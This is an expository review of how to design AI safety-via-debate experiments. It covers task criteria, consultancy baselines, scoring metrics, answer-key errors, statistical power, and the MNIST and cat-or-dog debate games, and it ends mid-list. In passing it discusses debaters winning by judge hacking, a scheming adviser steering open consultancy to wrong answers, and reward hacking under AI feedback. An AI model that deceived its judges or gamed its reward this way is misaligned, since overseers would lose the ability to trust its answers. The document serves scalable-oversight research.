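# Synthetic and Realistic Tasks in AI Debate Experiments

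## What a debate experiment needs from its questions

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check on their own. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, who decides which answer is right. The judge may be a human or a weaker AI model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train systems that might come to exceed human ability. The judge's verdicts serve as the reward, and the debaters learn to win. "Debate" also refers to techniques in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes the two because the voting methods have no judge to convince.

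In a debate, two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and that debater wins. The reward is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each has a reason to expose the faults in the other's case.

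Suppose two debaters are asked where the judge should go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The Alaska debater then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which seems to rule out Bali. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, even though some considerations, such as the beaches, have not come up.

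That omission is deliberate. Irving and colleagues picture the full case for an answer as a tree of every point and counterpoint, far too big to show to anyone. A debate follows one path through the tree. If both debaters are strong and each picks the reply most likely to win, the result on that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two professional Go players is better from one game between them. They also give an arithmetic example. Alice claims to know how many primes lie below some enormous number. Since checking her total directly would mean testing every number in the range, she also states the count for the lower half, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two counts is false too. Bob says which, and she has to split that half again. After enough splits they disagree about a single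 number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

The case for debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty is the most convincing strategy, and a system that learns to win debates learns to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell expect debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. A judge who drops a prejudice once someone points it out will judge better with a debate than without one, but a judge who accepts anything that flatters the prejudice will judge worse, and the best strategy against that second judge may be a persuasive falsehood. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is usually called judge hacking.

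### The missing answer key

To find out which of these happens, an experimenter has to run debates and count how often the judge reaches the right answer, which requires knowing the right answers. But Irving and Askell want to use debate for problems with no other source of truth, because anyone who had such a source would train on it directly. Without one, nobody can tell whether the judge reached the right answer.

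The formal theory has the same gap. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model the debate game with a function τ(q, a, w), which gives the distance between an answer *a* to a question *q* and the truth when the world is in state *w*. For most yes-or-no questions, τ is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an incorrect one. The "debate error" is the value of τ for the winning answer. The theory can assume τ, but an experimenter has to supply it for each question. The paper's examples of debatable questions range from a system of algebraic equations, through the choice of a restaurant, to the comparison of two immigration policies. Anyone can see who won a debate about the equations, so the convincing answer is also the accurate one. A misleading argument may win the debate about immigration policies, and τ is hardest to determine for that question.

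The same problem arises in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a training experiment in which a model judges whether a debater's original final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward, and reward hacking is getting the reward without doing the task. An experimenter with an answer key can see when the judge rewards a wrong answer, but could also have used the key in place of the judge.

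A debate experiment can use questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. The debate then succeeds if the side arguing for the correct answer wins. How much we can learn from such an experiment about questions without an answer key depends on how the experimenter chose the questions and what she compares debate with. One baseline is direct answering, in which the judge answers without any help. Another is consultancy, named in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Consultancy is "assigned" if the experimenter chooses the side and "open" if the adviser does. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate did better than assigned consultancy across its tasks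 but only sometimes did better than direct answering.

### Nine criteria for a task

Irving and Askell use "task" to mean the questions in dispute, together with any information that the debaters or the judge receive. In 2019 no AI system could hold a debate of this kind in natural language, so they planned experiments with people as both debaters and the judge. Each experiment would test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. A lie may be a winning strategy even if a debater picked at random loses with it, because a practised debater could use the same lie and win.

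In most such experiments one side has to lie, although nobody has to in the intended game. Irving and colleagues' reason is that if the honest debater beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained all the way to optimal play would become honest. Requiring one side to lie also keeps two human volunteers from both telling the truth, as they might otherwise be inclined to do.

Several of the examples below come from Michael and colleagues. In their task, two debaters have access to a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters that the judge has not read. They debate a question about the story that has two possible answers, with one debater arguing for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. Both may show the judge short quotations from the story.

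1. The experimenter knows the true answer from some source other than the debate. Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset with an answer key, and kept only those on which every annotator with unlimited reading time had agreed with the key. Some label errors, or at least doubtful labels, got through all the same. In surveys after each debate the debaters rated 10% of the questions as arguable and marked the official answer as wrong, or probably wrong, in another 3%. From this the experimenters put the best attainable accuracy at about 92.5%.

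2. The false answer is plausible. If it is not, the honest side wins however poor the judge is. QuALITY offers three wrong options per question, and Michael and colleagues used the one that annotators had most often marked as the best distractor. Kenton and colleagues cut multiple-choice questions down to two options by drawing the wrong one at random, which is quicker and presumably leaves the judge an easy choice now and then. The judge should not know the answer beforehand either. In the story debates the judges' opening estimates lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases.

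3. The debaters know more than the judge, since otherwise one could just ask the judge. Their advantage may be an information gap, where they see something that the judge does not, such as the story. Or it may be a capability gap, where all see the same material and the debaters reason better or have more background knowledge.

4. A complete argument for the right answer does not fit into the debate. If it did, the honest debater could write it out and ignore the opponent, and the experiment would test a proof instead of an exchange. Irving and Askell mention gambles as a problem case: would you prefer $2 for certain, or $1 with a chance of 40% and $3 otherwise? The gamble pays $2.20 on average, one line of arithmetic shows it, and a liar has little to say. In the story task each debater may quote at most 250 characters per turn, so a round reveals no more than about 1.8% of an average story.

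5. There are some checkable facts, which the judge can verify without trusting either debater. Two people who have seen a coin land cannot usefully debate the result before a judge who never sees the coin. In the story task the software highlights quotations that match the text word for word, so a debater can quote selectively but cannot invent a sentence.

6. The debaters give no tells. A tell is a sign of lying, such as a tone of voice or a pause, that would not carry over to an AI debater. Michael and colleagues noticed that the dishonest debater often took longer to write, so their platform withheld both speeches until both were in. Irving and Askell suggest showing judges a finished transcript, which hides the hesitation but also stops the judge from asking what a statement meant.

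7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for the statistics. The story experiment ran from February to August 2023 with 19 participants and produced 413 sessions over four conditions. Of these, 154 were debates between humans and 96 were consultancies with a human adviser; the judges were right in 84% and 74% of them respectively, and a ten-point difference on those numbers only just reaches significance (p = 0.04). AI judges are much cheaper. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. As their title warns, though, the two kinds of judge behaved differently, so the larger sample cannot stand in for the smaller one.

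8. The task touches a known bias (this one is optional). The point is to see whether debate corrects the bias or feeds it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) contains debates in which one side argued with a bias. Only 13 of 194 written explanations by the judges alluded to it, and 8 of those 13 judges sided with the biased debater anyway. That is nearly the same proportion as among judges who mentioned neither a bias nor a flaw in reasoning (104 of 162). Thirteen people are few, but there is no sign here that spotting a bias protected anyone from it.

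9. The task is realistic, ideally. It resembles the questions in science, mathematics or ethics for which people would eventually want to use debate. Carro and colleagues came some way towards this by writing claims about scientific and technological developments that few laypeople have heard of, such as mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

The criterion about argument length has a precise counterpart in theory. Kovařík and Carey study a simplified game in which debaters can only reveal one elementary feature of the world per turn. They prove that a debate of N rounds leads to the true answer whenever that answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features without the other's cooperation. A debate long enough for this guarantee to hold therefore doesn't need an opponent, and an experimenter learns about the interaction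 between the debaters only if the debate is shorter than that.

### Where the criteria collide

No one has found a task that meets all nine requirements, and Irving and Askell doubted that a single experiment could. They summarize the need for a known answer as "not too hard" and the need for a plausible false answer as "not too easy".

Questions that are both hard and reliably labelled can be difficult to find. When Elasky and colleagues searched the available benchmarks for problems with verifiable answers, they found that most were either noisily labelled or saturated, meaning that current models already solve nearly everything. They settled on 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, in which the solver has to infer the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares. Their strongest debater already solved 62.5% of the puzzles, so these may not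 stay hard for long. Selecting for difficulty also brings in mislabelled questions, because a question with a wrong answer key looks hard when able people and models keep failing it. Requiring annotators to be unanimous, as in the story task, only partly prevents this. Of the debates in which the judge chose wrongly, Michael and colleagues traced 13% at least in part to a faulty question.

Few people are both experts in a subject and skilled liars. A physicist has spent years learning to state things correctly and very little time constructing coherent false accounts. Irving and Askell make an exception, perhaps, for lawyers, politicians and philosophers. When the dishonest debater lies clumsily, the honest side wins and experimenters wrongly credit the protocol. Irving and Askell worried about this kind of error most, because it would create confidence in a method that fails. Michael and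 colleagues avoided the problem by recruiting 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, who argued well but had no special knowledge, and using the hidden story to supply that knowledge. This meant that the debaters' only advantage was information.

This problem remains when AI models replace the people. Developers train their models to be honest, and Kenton and colleagues note that such training may hamper a model that has to argue for the wrong answer. In the story experiment, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 lied as the consultant and 74% when it told the truth, so its lies seem to have been easy to detect. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a related finding, stated in its title. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to keep to a consistent position because they feared that two truthful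 models would end up making the same argument in different words. An AI debater may therefore show signs that it is arguing for the wrong answer, but those signs could disappear if its training rewarded it for winning.

Tests of bias need questions with reliable answers, but people tend to disagree about the answers on subjects where judges have strong prejudices. Irving and Askell suggest using partial ground truth. In a well-known field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out about 5,000 résumés under names that sounded either white or African American, and the name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicant should get the job, but most people would agree that the answer should not depend on the name, and a debate about a résumé could use that principle as ground truth.

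Carro and colleagues used factual misconceptions instead. Someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to accept that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when it actually constrained an existing market. The experimenters can measure that belief beforehand, and they know it is false. But few people care much about supersonic aircraft, so a misconception of this kind is probably easier to give up than a moral conviction. Probability puzzles have exact answers and elicit documented biases, but many of them, like the $2 gamble, don't meet the length requirement.

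Realism conflicts with nearly every other criterion on the list. An experimenter who draws images at random has an endless supply of questions and a certain answer to each. Carro and colleagues wanted questions a layperson could not settle, so they wrote ten pairs of statements on each of ten topics by hand. Questions closer to real use are harder still to supply, because experts are scarce and expensive, judges arrive with opinions, and often no agreed answer exists. Irving and Askell therefore proposed to begin with synthetic tasks and work upwards, using different experiments to cover different criteria. They acknowledged that this takes extra time and that separate experiments might never show how two criteria interact. For example, judges might handle plausible lies well and prejudices well, but fail when a plausible lie appeals to a prejudice.

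### Three questions inside "synthetic" and "realistic"

Michael and colleagues present the hidden-story task as the first realistic task on which anyone had shown that debate helps. Kenton and colleagues describe the judge in such tasks as artificially limited. These descriptions are compatible because "realistic" and "artificial" don't distinguish between three things that vary separately: how the experimenter knows the truth, where the debaters' advantage comes from, and how closely the question resembles the intended use.

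There are several ways of knowing the truth, and each has its own weak point.

| How the experimenter knows | Example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| By construction | She picked the hidden picture and knows that it shows a cat | The question may resemble nothing of interest |
| By test | A program passes or fails a set of test cases | The tests may pass a faulty program |
| By proof or calculation | The number of primes below a given number | A short proof leaves nothing to debate |
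| By expert agreement | Specialists, or careful readers, give the same answer | They may share an error, or the question may be ambiguous |
| By later outcome | Who wins a poker game next week | There is a wait, and luck plays a part |
| Not at all | A question of taste or value | She can measure persuasion but not accuracy |

The last row is also a workable option. The 2025 experiment on AI debaters' beliefs used subjective questions so that neither the judge nor the debaters had access to a ground truth. This is closer to some intended uses of debate than any dataset with an answer key. Such an experiment can show who persuades whom, and whether a debater argues better for a position it already holds, but it cannot show that debate led a judge to the right answer.

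Irving and colleagues wanted debaters who were better than humans at the task but had none, so they substituted debaters who knew more than the judge. The designer can set the size of this information gap exactly by deciding how many characters or pixels the debaters may reveal. However, the gap may reward debaters for fetching evidence rather than for helping the judge check an argument. A debater who has read a story that the judge hasn't can help simply by quoting the relevant passage, and Elasky and colleagues point out that the benefit of debate weakens once the judge can see the passage too. On their reading, some of the earlier gains came from fetching evidence. Kenton and colleagues add that future systems will probably exceed people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge all at once, and hiding a document from the judge reproduces little of that advantage.

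A capability gap is closer to the eventual situation but harder to control. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%, though both could see the whole puzzle. The experimenters could set this gap only by choosing among available models. Carro and colleagues relied on public leaderboards to establish that their debater was stronger than their AI judges, and they acknowledge that this is a limited measure. If a judge turns out to be too strong to need the debate or too weak to follow it, experimenters can only try another model.

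Resemblance to intended use is the loosest of the three requirements, and it involves more than subject matter. The 2018 proposal's sample questions include whether to interview a job applicant, given her résumé and links to her past work, and whether an enormous image of the sky supports cosmic inflation. In both, the evidence is too large to take in at once, and in the first, the judge is likely to have opinions already. Short physics questions may share a topic with the cosmic inflation example but have neither of these features.

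In the hidden-story task, agreement among careful readers determines the correct answer, and the gap between debaters and judge is one of information. The task only partly resembles the intended use of debate. The source is far too long to show the judge, as a scientific literature would be, but the judge needs no technical knowledge and has no prior view of a fictional plot. Michael and colleagues list the absence of strong prior views among their limitations. Replacing the story with a programming problem that everyone can see makes a set of tests the source of truth, turns the gap into one of capability, and changes the subject. If debate then helps in one experiment and not in the other, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

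Kenton and colleagues made a cleaner comparison possible with GPQA, a set of very difficult graduate-level science questions. They ran it once with an explanatory article that only the debaters saw and once with no article. The questions and answer key stayed the same, so only the source of the debaters' advantage changed.

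## Choosing the comparison, the score and the number of questions

After choosing a task, an experimenter has to decide what to compare debate with, how to score the judge and how many questions to ask. The same verdicts can count for or against debate depending on these decisions.

In an invented example, an AI adviser knows the right answer to 80 of 100 questions, each with two possible answers. One judge reads a debate on every question and gets 75 right. A second judge reads no debates and believes whatever the adviser argues. Under assigned consultancy, where the adviser must argue for the right answer on half the questions and the wrong answer on the other half, the second judge scores 50%, so debate is 25 points better. Under open consultancy, where the adviser argues for the answer it believes, the second judge scores 80%, so the same debates are 5 points worse.

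### Assigned or open consultancy

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argued that researchers should drop assigned consultancy and test debate against open consultancy. The adviser picks a side and justifies it, and a non-expert estimates the probability that this side is right. That probability is the adviser's reward in training. Afterwards, the experimenter takes the side the adviser picks as the answer.

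Roger defends letting an adviser that might be scheming choose its own side by arguing that training makes the adviser maximize how convincing it is. If the best case for the correct answer is more convincing than the best case for the incorrect one, and the adviser knows this, even a schemer gets the most reward by arguing for the correct answer.

He also describes a situation in which open consultancy beats debate. The truth is slightly more convincing on average, but how convincing an argument is varies a lot between questions, and the adviser cannot predict the variation. If convincingness averages 0.1 for the true side and −0.1 for the false side, each with a standard deviation of 1 (the model is Roger's, but I made up the numbers), the honest side wins only about 56% of debates. In open consultancy, the adviser always picks the truth because it is more likely to convince the judge.

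This result assumes that an argument is equally convincing alone and next to its rebuttal. Akbir Khan, a researcher in scalable oversight (the supervision of AI systems by weaker judges), rejects that assumption. He says he could write plausible arguments both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge would accept either one if shown it alone but would have to choose if shown both. He says debate works because of this comparison. Roger conceded that open consultancy will probably do worse than debate for very smart AIs, but thought it unclear for which tasks this starts to matter.

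On questions where lies are at least as convincing as the truth, a scheming adviser can always get open consultancy to give the wrong answer, while assigned consultancy is still right half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew this about a question would toss a coin instead of consulting an AI. But experimenters don't know in advance whether lies will convince, and they need advisers who lie to find out. I think this is the best argument for assigned consultancy, because oversight has to work against an adversary and so experimenters have to test it against one. Kenton and colleagues describe the assigned version as a simulation of the worst case, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

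In a reply to Roger's post, a researcher who had used even sides in earlier experiments gave a statistical reason for doing so. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising anything, which leaves only ten points for one method to improve on another. Differences are easier to see when the judge starts from 50%. The researcher also argued that open consultancy should be compared with "open" debate, in which a model trained by debate also chooses its own answer. Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to get debate to work, but he still wanted the strongest alternative as the baseline for people asking how best to use an untrusted expert.

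Assigned consultancy has another weakness. An adviser told to argue for a wrong answer is in a different position from one that is sincerely mistaken. The judge's position is different too, because he knows that half the advice is false, whereas people ordinarily expect an AI to be right and may be misled by that expectation. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that an open adviser makes its mistakes on harder questions, whereas the experimenter assigns wrong answers regardless of difficulty.

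Kenton and colleagues ran both versions. When their adviser could choose which answer to argue for, it picked the right one on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of questions with images. When it picked the wrong answer, judges did much worse in open consultancy than in open debate, where a second debater attacked its choice. Judges did slightly better in consultancy when it picked the right answer. Roger pointed out in a comment that they had not tested advisers trained to be as convincing as possible, so his main claim remains unresolved.

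They had the adviser argue for both answers to every question and separately recorded which answer it gave when asked directly. For open consultancy, they kept only the transcripts in which the adviser argued for the answer it had given directly. This procedure is worth copying because it lets an experimenter report both baselines with little more work than one requires.

She should also report what the judge would have scored by copying the adviser. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of the constructed language Lojban, and let them question a language model whose answers were right on exactly three of the four. People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. This is a large gain, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model.

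Beating both the unaided person and the model does not prove good oversight either. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with more hopeful results, they found that on factual questions people did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the model. The participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. That strategy would beat both baselines without anyone checking an argument, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

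Finally, a baseline can be weak because of its instructions. On one pair of models, Elasky and colleagues measured a gain of 14.0 points for debate over open consultancy. They then removed several passages from the judge's prompt that told it to distrust the adviser and verify everything itself. Consultancy improved, debate hardly changed, and the gain fell to 7.3 points. To check whether debate gained merely from having a second speaker, they also added a second independent adviser to consultancy. This made no significant difference with one pair of models and made the judge worse with another.

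### Accuracy when most proposals are right

In the invented example, the debate judge is less accurate than the trusting judge but may still be the better supervisor. Suppose the adviser's answer is a proposal that each judge approves or rejects, and the debate judge's 75 correct verdicts are 64 approvals and 11 rejections.

| | Approves everything | Reads the debates |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals approved | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
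| Wrong proposals rejected | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.32 |

All three scores come from four counts: right proposals approved (true positives, TP), wrong proposals approved (false positives, FP), wrong proposals rejected (true negatives, TN) and right proposals rejected (false negatives, FN). Accuracy is (TP + TN) divided by the total.

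The F1 score for approvals is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of approved proposals that are right, and recall, the share of right proposals that the judge approves. The F1 score for rejections is 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, so rejections count for half of the score even when few proposals are wrong. If a fifth of the proposals are wrong, a judge who approves everything has an F1 of 0.89 for approvals and 0 for rejections, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.44.

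The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a judge who guesses gets about 0. For a judge who approves everything, the formula gives 0/0, which statisticians conventionally set to 0.

Accuracy is enough when half the proposals are right in every arm of the experiment, as with assigned sides, because a judge who approves everything then scores only 50%. If a model proposes its own answers, the experimenter needs a score that accounts separately for rejections. Elasky and colleagues chose such a score, macro-F1, because judges tend to agree with one-sided advice.

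Macro-F1 can rise even when a judge gets no better at telling right proposals from wrong ones. If 80% of proposals are right, a judge who approves 80% of all proposals at random scores about 0.50, while a judge who approves everything scores 0.44. A protocol that only made judges approve less often could therefore appear to help by six points. The Matthews coefficient is 0 for both judges, which makes it the better choice when approval rates differ between arms or drift over time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* defines reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient, partly because the coefficient can show hacking towards either too many approvals or too many rejections.

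But the Matthews coefficient still depends on the share of proposals that are right. A judge who approves 80% of right proposals and rejects 55% of wrong ones gets 0.36 if half the proposals are right, 0.32 if 80% are and 0.18 if 95% are. In a training run where the proposer improves, the coefficient can fall even if the judge is as good as before. Publishing the four counts is safest because readers can work out any of these scores from them.

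When judges give probabilities, an experimenter can score those as well as accuracy. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who first read AI-written arguments for both answers ended at 73% accuracy and the others at 69%, though the planned test found no significant advantage. The group that read the arguments did significantly worse on the Brier score, which is the mean squared distance between the stated probabilities and the truth (0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better). An experimenter who chose the score after seeing the data could have reported either result.

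### Errors in the answer key

Suppose the answer key is wrong on a proportion *e* of two-way questions, and that these errors have nothing to do with how the judge decides. Let *a* be the judge's true accuracy. The key marks him right if he is right and the key is too, or if he is wrong and so is the key:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a(1 − 2e) + e

Measured gains therefore shrink by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. With *e* = 0.1, a rise from 60% to 70% appears as a rise from 58% to 66%, and a perfect judge scores 90%.

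We can also run the formula backwards to estimate true accuracy from measured accuracy. If we read the 92.5% ceiling that Michael and colleagues estimated for their story debates as a label error rate of 7.5%, their measured accuracies of 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy correspond to true accuracies of about 90% and 78%, a gap of 12 points instead of 10. The correction makes the estimated gap less biased but no more certain, because it widens the margin of error by the same factor.

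The more dangerous errors are the ones that the key shares with the debaters. Let *g* be the true gain from debate on correctly labelled questions and *b* the true gain on mislabelled ones. On a mislabelled question every move towards the truth counts as a loss, so

measured gain = (1 − e)g − eb, while true gain = (1 − e)g + eb

Take *e* = 0.1 and *g* = 10 points again, and suppose that a model with the debaters' misconceptions wrote the key. On the mislabelled questions, both debaters share the key's error, so the one defending the false answer argues well, its opponent argues weakly, and debate lowers the judge's true accuracy by 40 points. The experimenter measures a gain of 13 points when the true gain is 5. If the debaters are instead right where the key is wrong, and raise the judge's true accuracy on those questions by 40 points, the experimenter measures a gain of 5 points when the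 true gain is 13.

An audit of the answer key has to cover the questions that the judge seems to have got wrong and a random sample of those the judge apparently got right. Debate transcripts can be good for finding errors in the key when the judge's verdict disagrees with it. But if the judge, the debaters and the key all share a mistake, the verdict is scored as correct, and an audit of only the apparent errors would miss it.

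### How many judgments, on how many questions

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect which really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, with accuracies p₁ and p₂ in two independent arms, the number of judgments per arm is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% takes about 353 judgments per arm. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the same rise is measured as 58% to 66%, and detecting it takes about 574 judgments per arm. With no label errors, detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample needed.

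An experiment with too few judgments often ends in an inconclusive null result. Elasky and colleagues handled this problem well. They found no significant gain from debate on two pairs of models, and calculated that they would have had an 80% chance of detecting gains of 0.033 and 0.046 in macro-F1. They concluded that any gain was probably below three to five points, not that it was zero.

These sample sizes assume that every judgment is independent, which fails if judges answer many questions about the same few stories. One story may simply be easier to debate than another. Let each story supply *m* judgments with variance σ² each, and let *r* be the correlation between two judgments on the same story. The sum of one story's judgments then has variance

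mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r]

because every judgment contributes its own variance and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes rσ². With *k* independent stories there are n = km judgments, and the variance of their average is (σ²/n)[1 + (m − 1)r]. Independent judgments would give σ²/n, so the effective sample size is

n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Suppose an experimenter collects 400 judgments on 4 stories, and *r* is only 0.05. Then *m* is 100, the divisor is 5.95, and the 400 judgments are equivalent to about 67 independent ones. Collecting more judgments on the same stories would add little, because the effective sample size can never exceed *k*/*r*, or 80. If the same 400 judgments were spread over 40 stories, they would be equivalent to about 276 independent ones.

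This matters most with AI judges, because it is easy to collect many verdicts from them. Kenton and colleagues made about 5 million calls to models but used 128 questions per task. If a judge is right on 70% of 128 questions, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, however many times it judges each question. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges a related problem. It treats repeated attempts at the same mathematics question as independent, so its stated probability of 99.87% that debate reached the higher peak accuracy is overconfident.

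Using the same questions in both arms recovers some of the lost precision, because each question's difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Debate may still help more on some questions than on others. Elasky and colleagues allowed for this variation by resampling whole problems 10,000 times and recalculating the difference between debate and consultancy each time. Resampling single verdicts would have counted a problem with several verdicts as several problems.

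The formula also applies to people, since someone who is gullible on one question is probably gullible on the next. Recchia and colleagues limited this effect by asking each participant only four questions from a pool of 192. They planned an analysis that allowed for differences between participants and between questions. With so few answers per person, some of the models did not converge, and they also reported simpler ones.

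### What to settle before collecting data

Recchia and colleagues published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, but later had to correct some logical errors in the plan. A plan for a debate experiment should settle at least the following.

1. The baselines, and the claim that each would support. Include direct answering and the score for simply copying the adviser. Give the judge equally careful instructions in every arm.
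2. How often the adviser or proposer is right, from a pilot if necessary.
3. One main score, with a rule for ties and unusable verdicts. Publish the four counts whatever the score.
4. What judges believe beforehand. Ask for a probability before they read anything and again afterwards, so that knowledge they brought with them does not pass for an effect of debate.
5. The smallest gain worth detecting, and the number of judgments it takes after allowing for label errors.
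6. The number of separate questions, stories and judges, with a guess at *r*. When in doubt, buy more questions before more verdicts.
7. The audit of the answer key. Whoever does it should not know which arm a verdict came from, and a question that fails should leave every arm.
8. Grounds for excluding a judge. Recchia and colleagues excluded and replaced people who averaged less than two minutes per question or failed more than three comprehension checks.
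9. The number of comparisons and the correction for making several. With five comparisons at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23% if the tests are independent.

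## Starting with synthetic games about images

Images are the easiest source of separate questions whose answers are known for certain. The experimenter can also create an information gap by showing the debaters the whole image and the judge almost none of it. Irving and colleagues tested debate this way in 2018. The full image represented a body of information too large for a person to read, and each revealed pixel represented one point made in a discussion.

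### The digit experiment

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and drawn in white on black. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network, the judge, to name a digit from six lit pixels picked at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Another judge, trained on four pixels, was right 48.2% of the time. The researchers stopped training both judges before the debates, since further training would have relied on the right answers, which debate is supposed to do without.

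In each game both debaters saw the image and declared a digit, one true and one false. They took turns revealing lit pixels until the judge had six (or four). They could not misreport a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones. The judge compared only its scores for the two declared digits, and the debater whose digit scored higher won. In a game that Irving and colleagues illustrate, the liar claims that a 5 is a 6 and reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom. The honest debater answers with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no lit pixels.

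The debaters were search programs rather than trained networks. They chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations against the actual judge. This search approximates debaters at the end of ideal training. The liar got nine attempts at every image, one for each false digit, and won if any succeeded.

| What the judge saw | Six pixels | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 59.4% | 48.2% |
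| Debate, liar free to change the false digit | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Debate, liar declares the false digit first | 88.9% | 85.2% |

Irving and colleagues suggest that an image usually contains more pixels that demonstrate the truth than pixels that demonstrate a lie. Much of the gain from debate depends on making the liar name a digit in advance. The honest debater then only has to find pixels that count against that digit. Without this rule, the same two or three pixels have to count against all nine wrong digits.

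The honest side also did better when it moved second. With six pixels and a declared lie, it won 90.4% of games moving second and 87.4% moving first. Without the declaration, it won 81.5% and 67.4%. Kovařík and Carey prove that moving second is never a disadvantage in their simplified game. An experimenter who always has the honest side move second will therefore overstate how well debate works.

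Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, but the judge's errors on random pixels had no such pattern. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that debaters could reveal only lit pixels. The easiest way to refute an 8 is to reveal a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, which debaters were not allowed to do.

### What this judge can show about people

The judge was a network trained to read digits from random pixels, with no training in judging debates. It treated each pixel as randomly chosen, even though the lying debater had chosen half of them. Unlike the network, a person who knew this could discount the liar's pixels, but might also misunderstand the question, favour one answer from the start or be swayed by a confident tone.

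The experiment can show that a weak judge does better when two opponents choose the evidence than when it is chosen at random, and that a change in the rules can make a difference of 15 or 25 points. It can't show whether people recognise the better argument, because the game contains no arguments. Irving and colleagues describe such judges as models that "metaphorically represent humans" and wanted later experiments to use people, or models trained on people's judgments. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI systems on human feedback, calls the digit results promising but asks whether telling the truth remains easier than lying when statements are hard to check. The digit game can't test this, because every pixel the judge sees is genuine.

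### Cat or dog

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people play the two debaters and the judge. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge sees a blank background. One debater argues for the right animal and the other for the wrong one. They can say anything and draw rectangles on the photograph, which the judge sees as empty outlines. Each debater may also reveal one pixel per game. The website shows the judge that pixel's true colour, which is the only kind of evidence the judge does not have to take on trust.

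Suppose Alice, who is honest, draws a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob says the photograph shows a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. Bob now has to say what colour is there, and if he lies, Alice can reveal a pixel.

The right to reveal a pixel matters even when nobody uses it. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so if he leaves it hidden, the judge can assume she is right. Letting each debater reveal one pixel is therefore enough to discourage false claims about the colour of any pixel in the photograph.

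Irving and colleagues played the game informally at OpenAI, and the honest side usually won. They found lying extremely difficult when both debaters knew how to play, but left formal experiments to later work.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* scores the game against its nine criteria for a debate task, and the game meets six of them:

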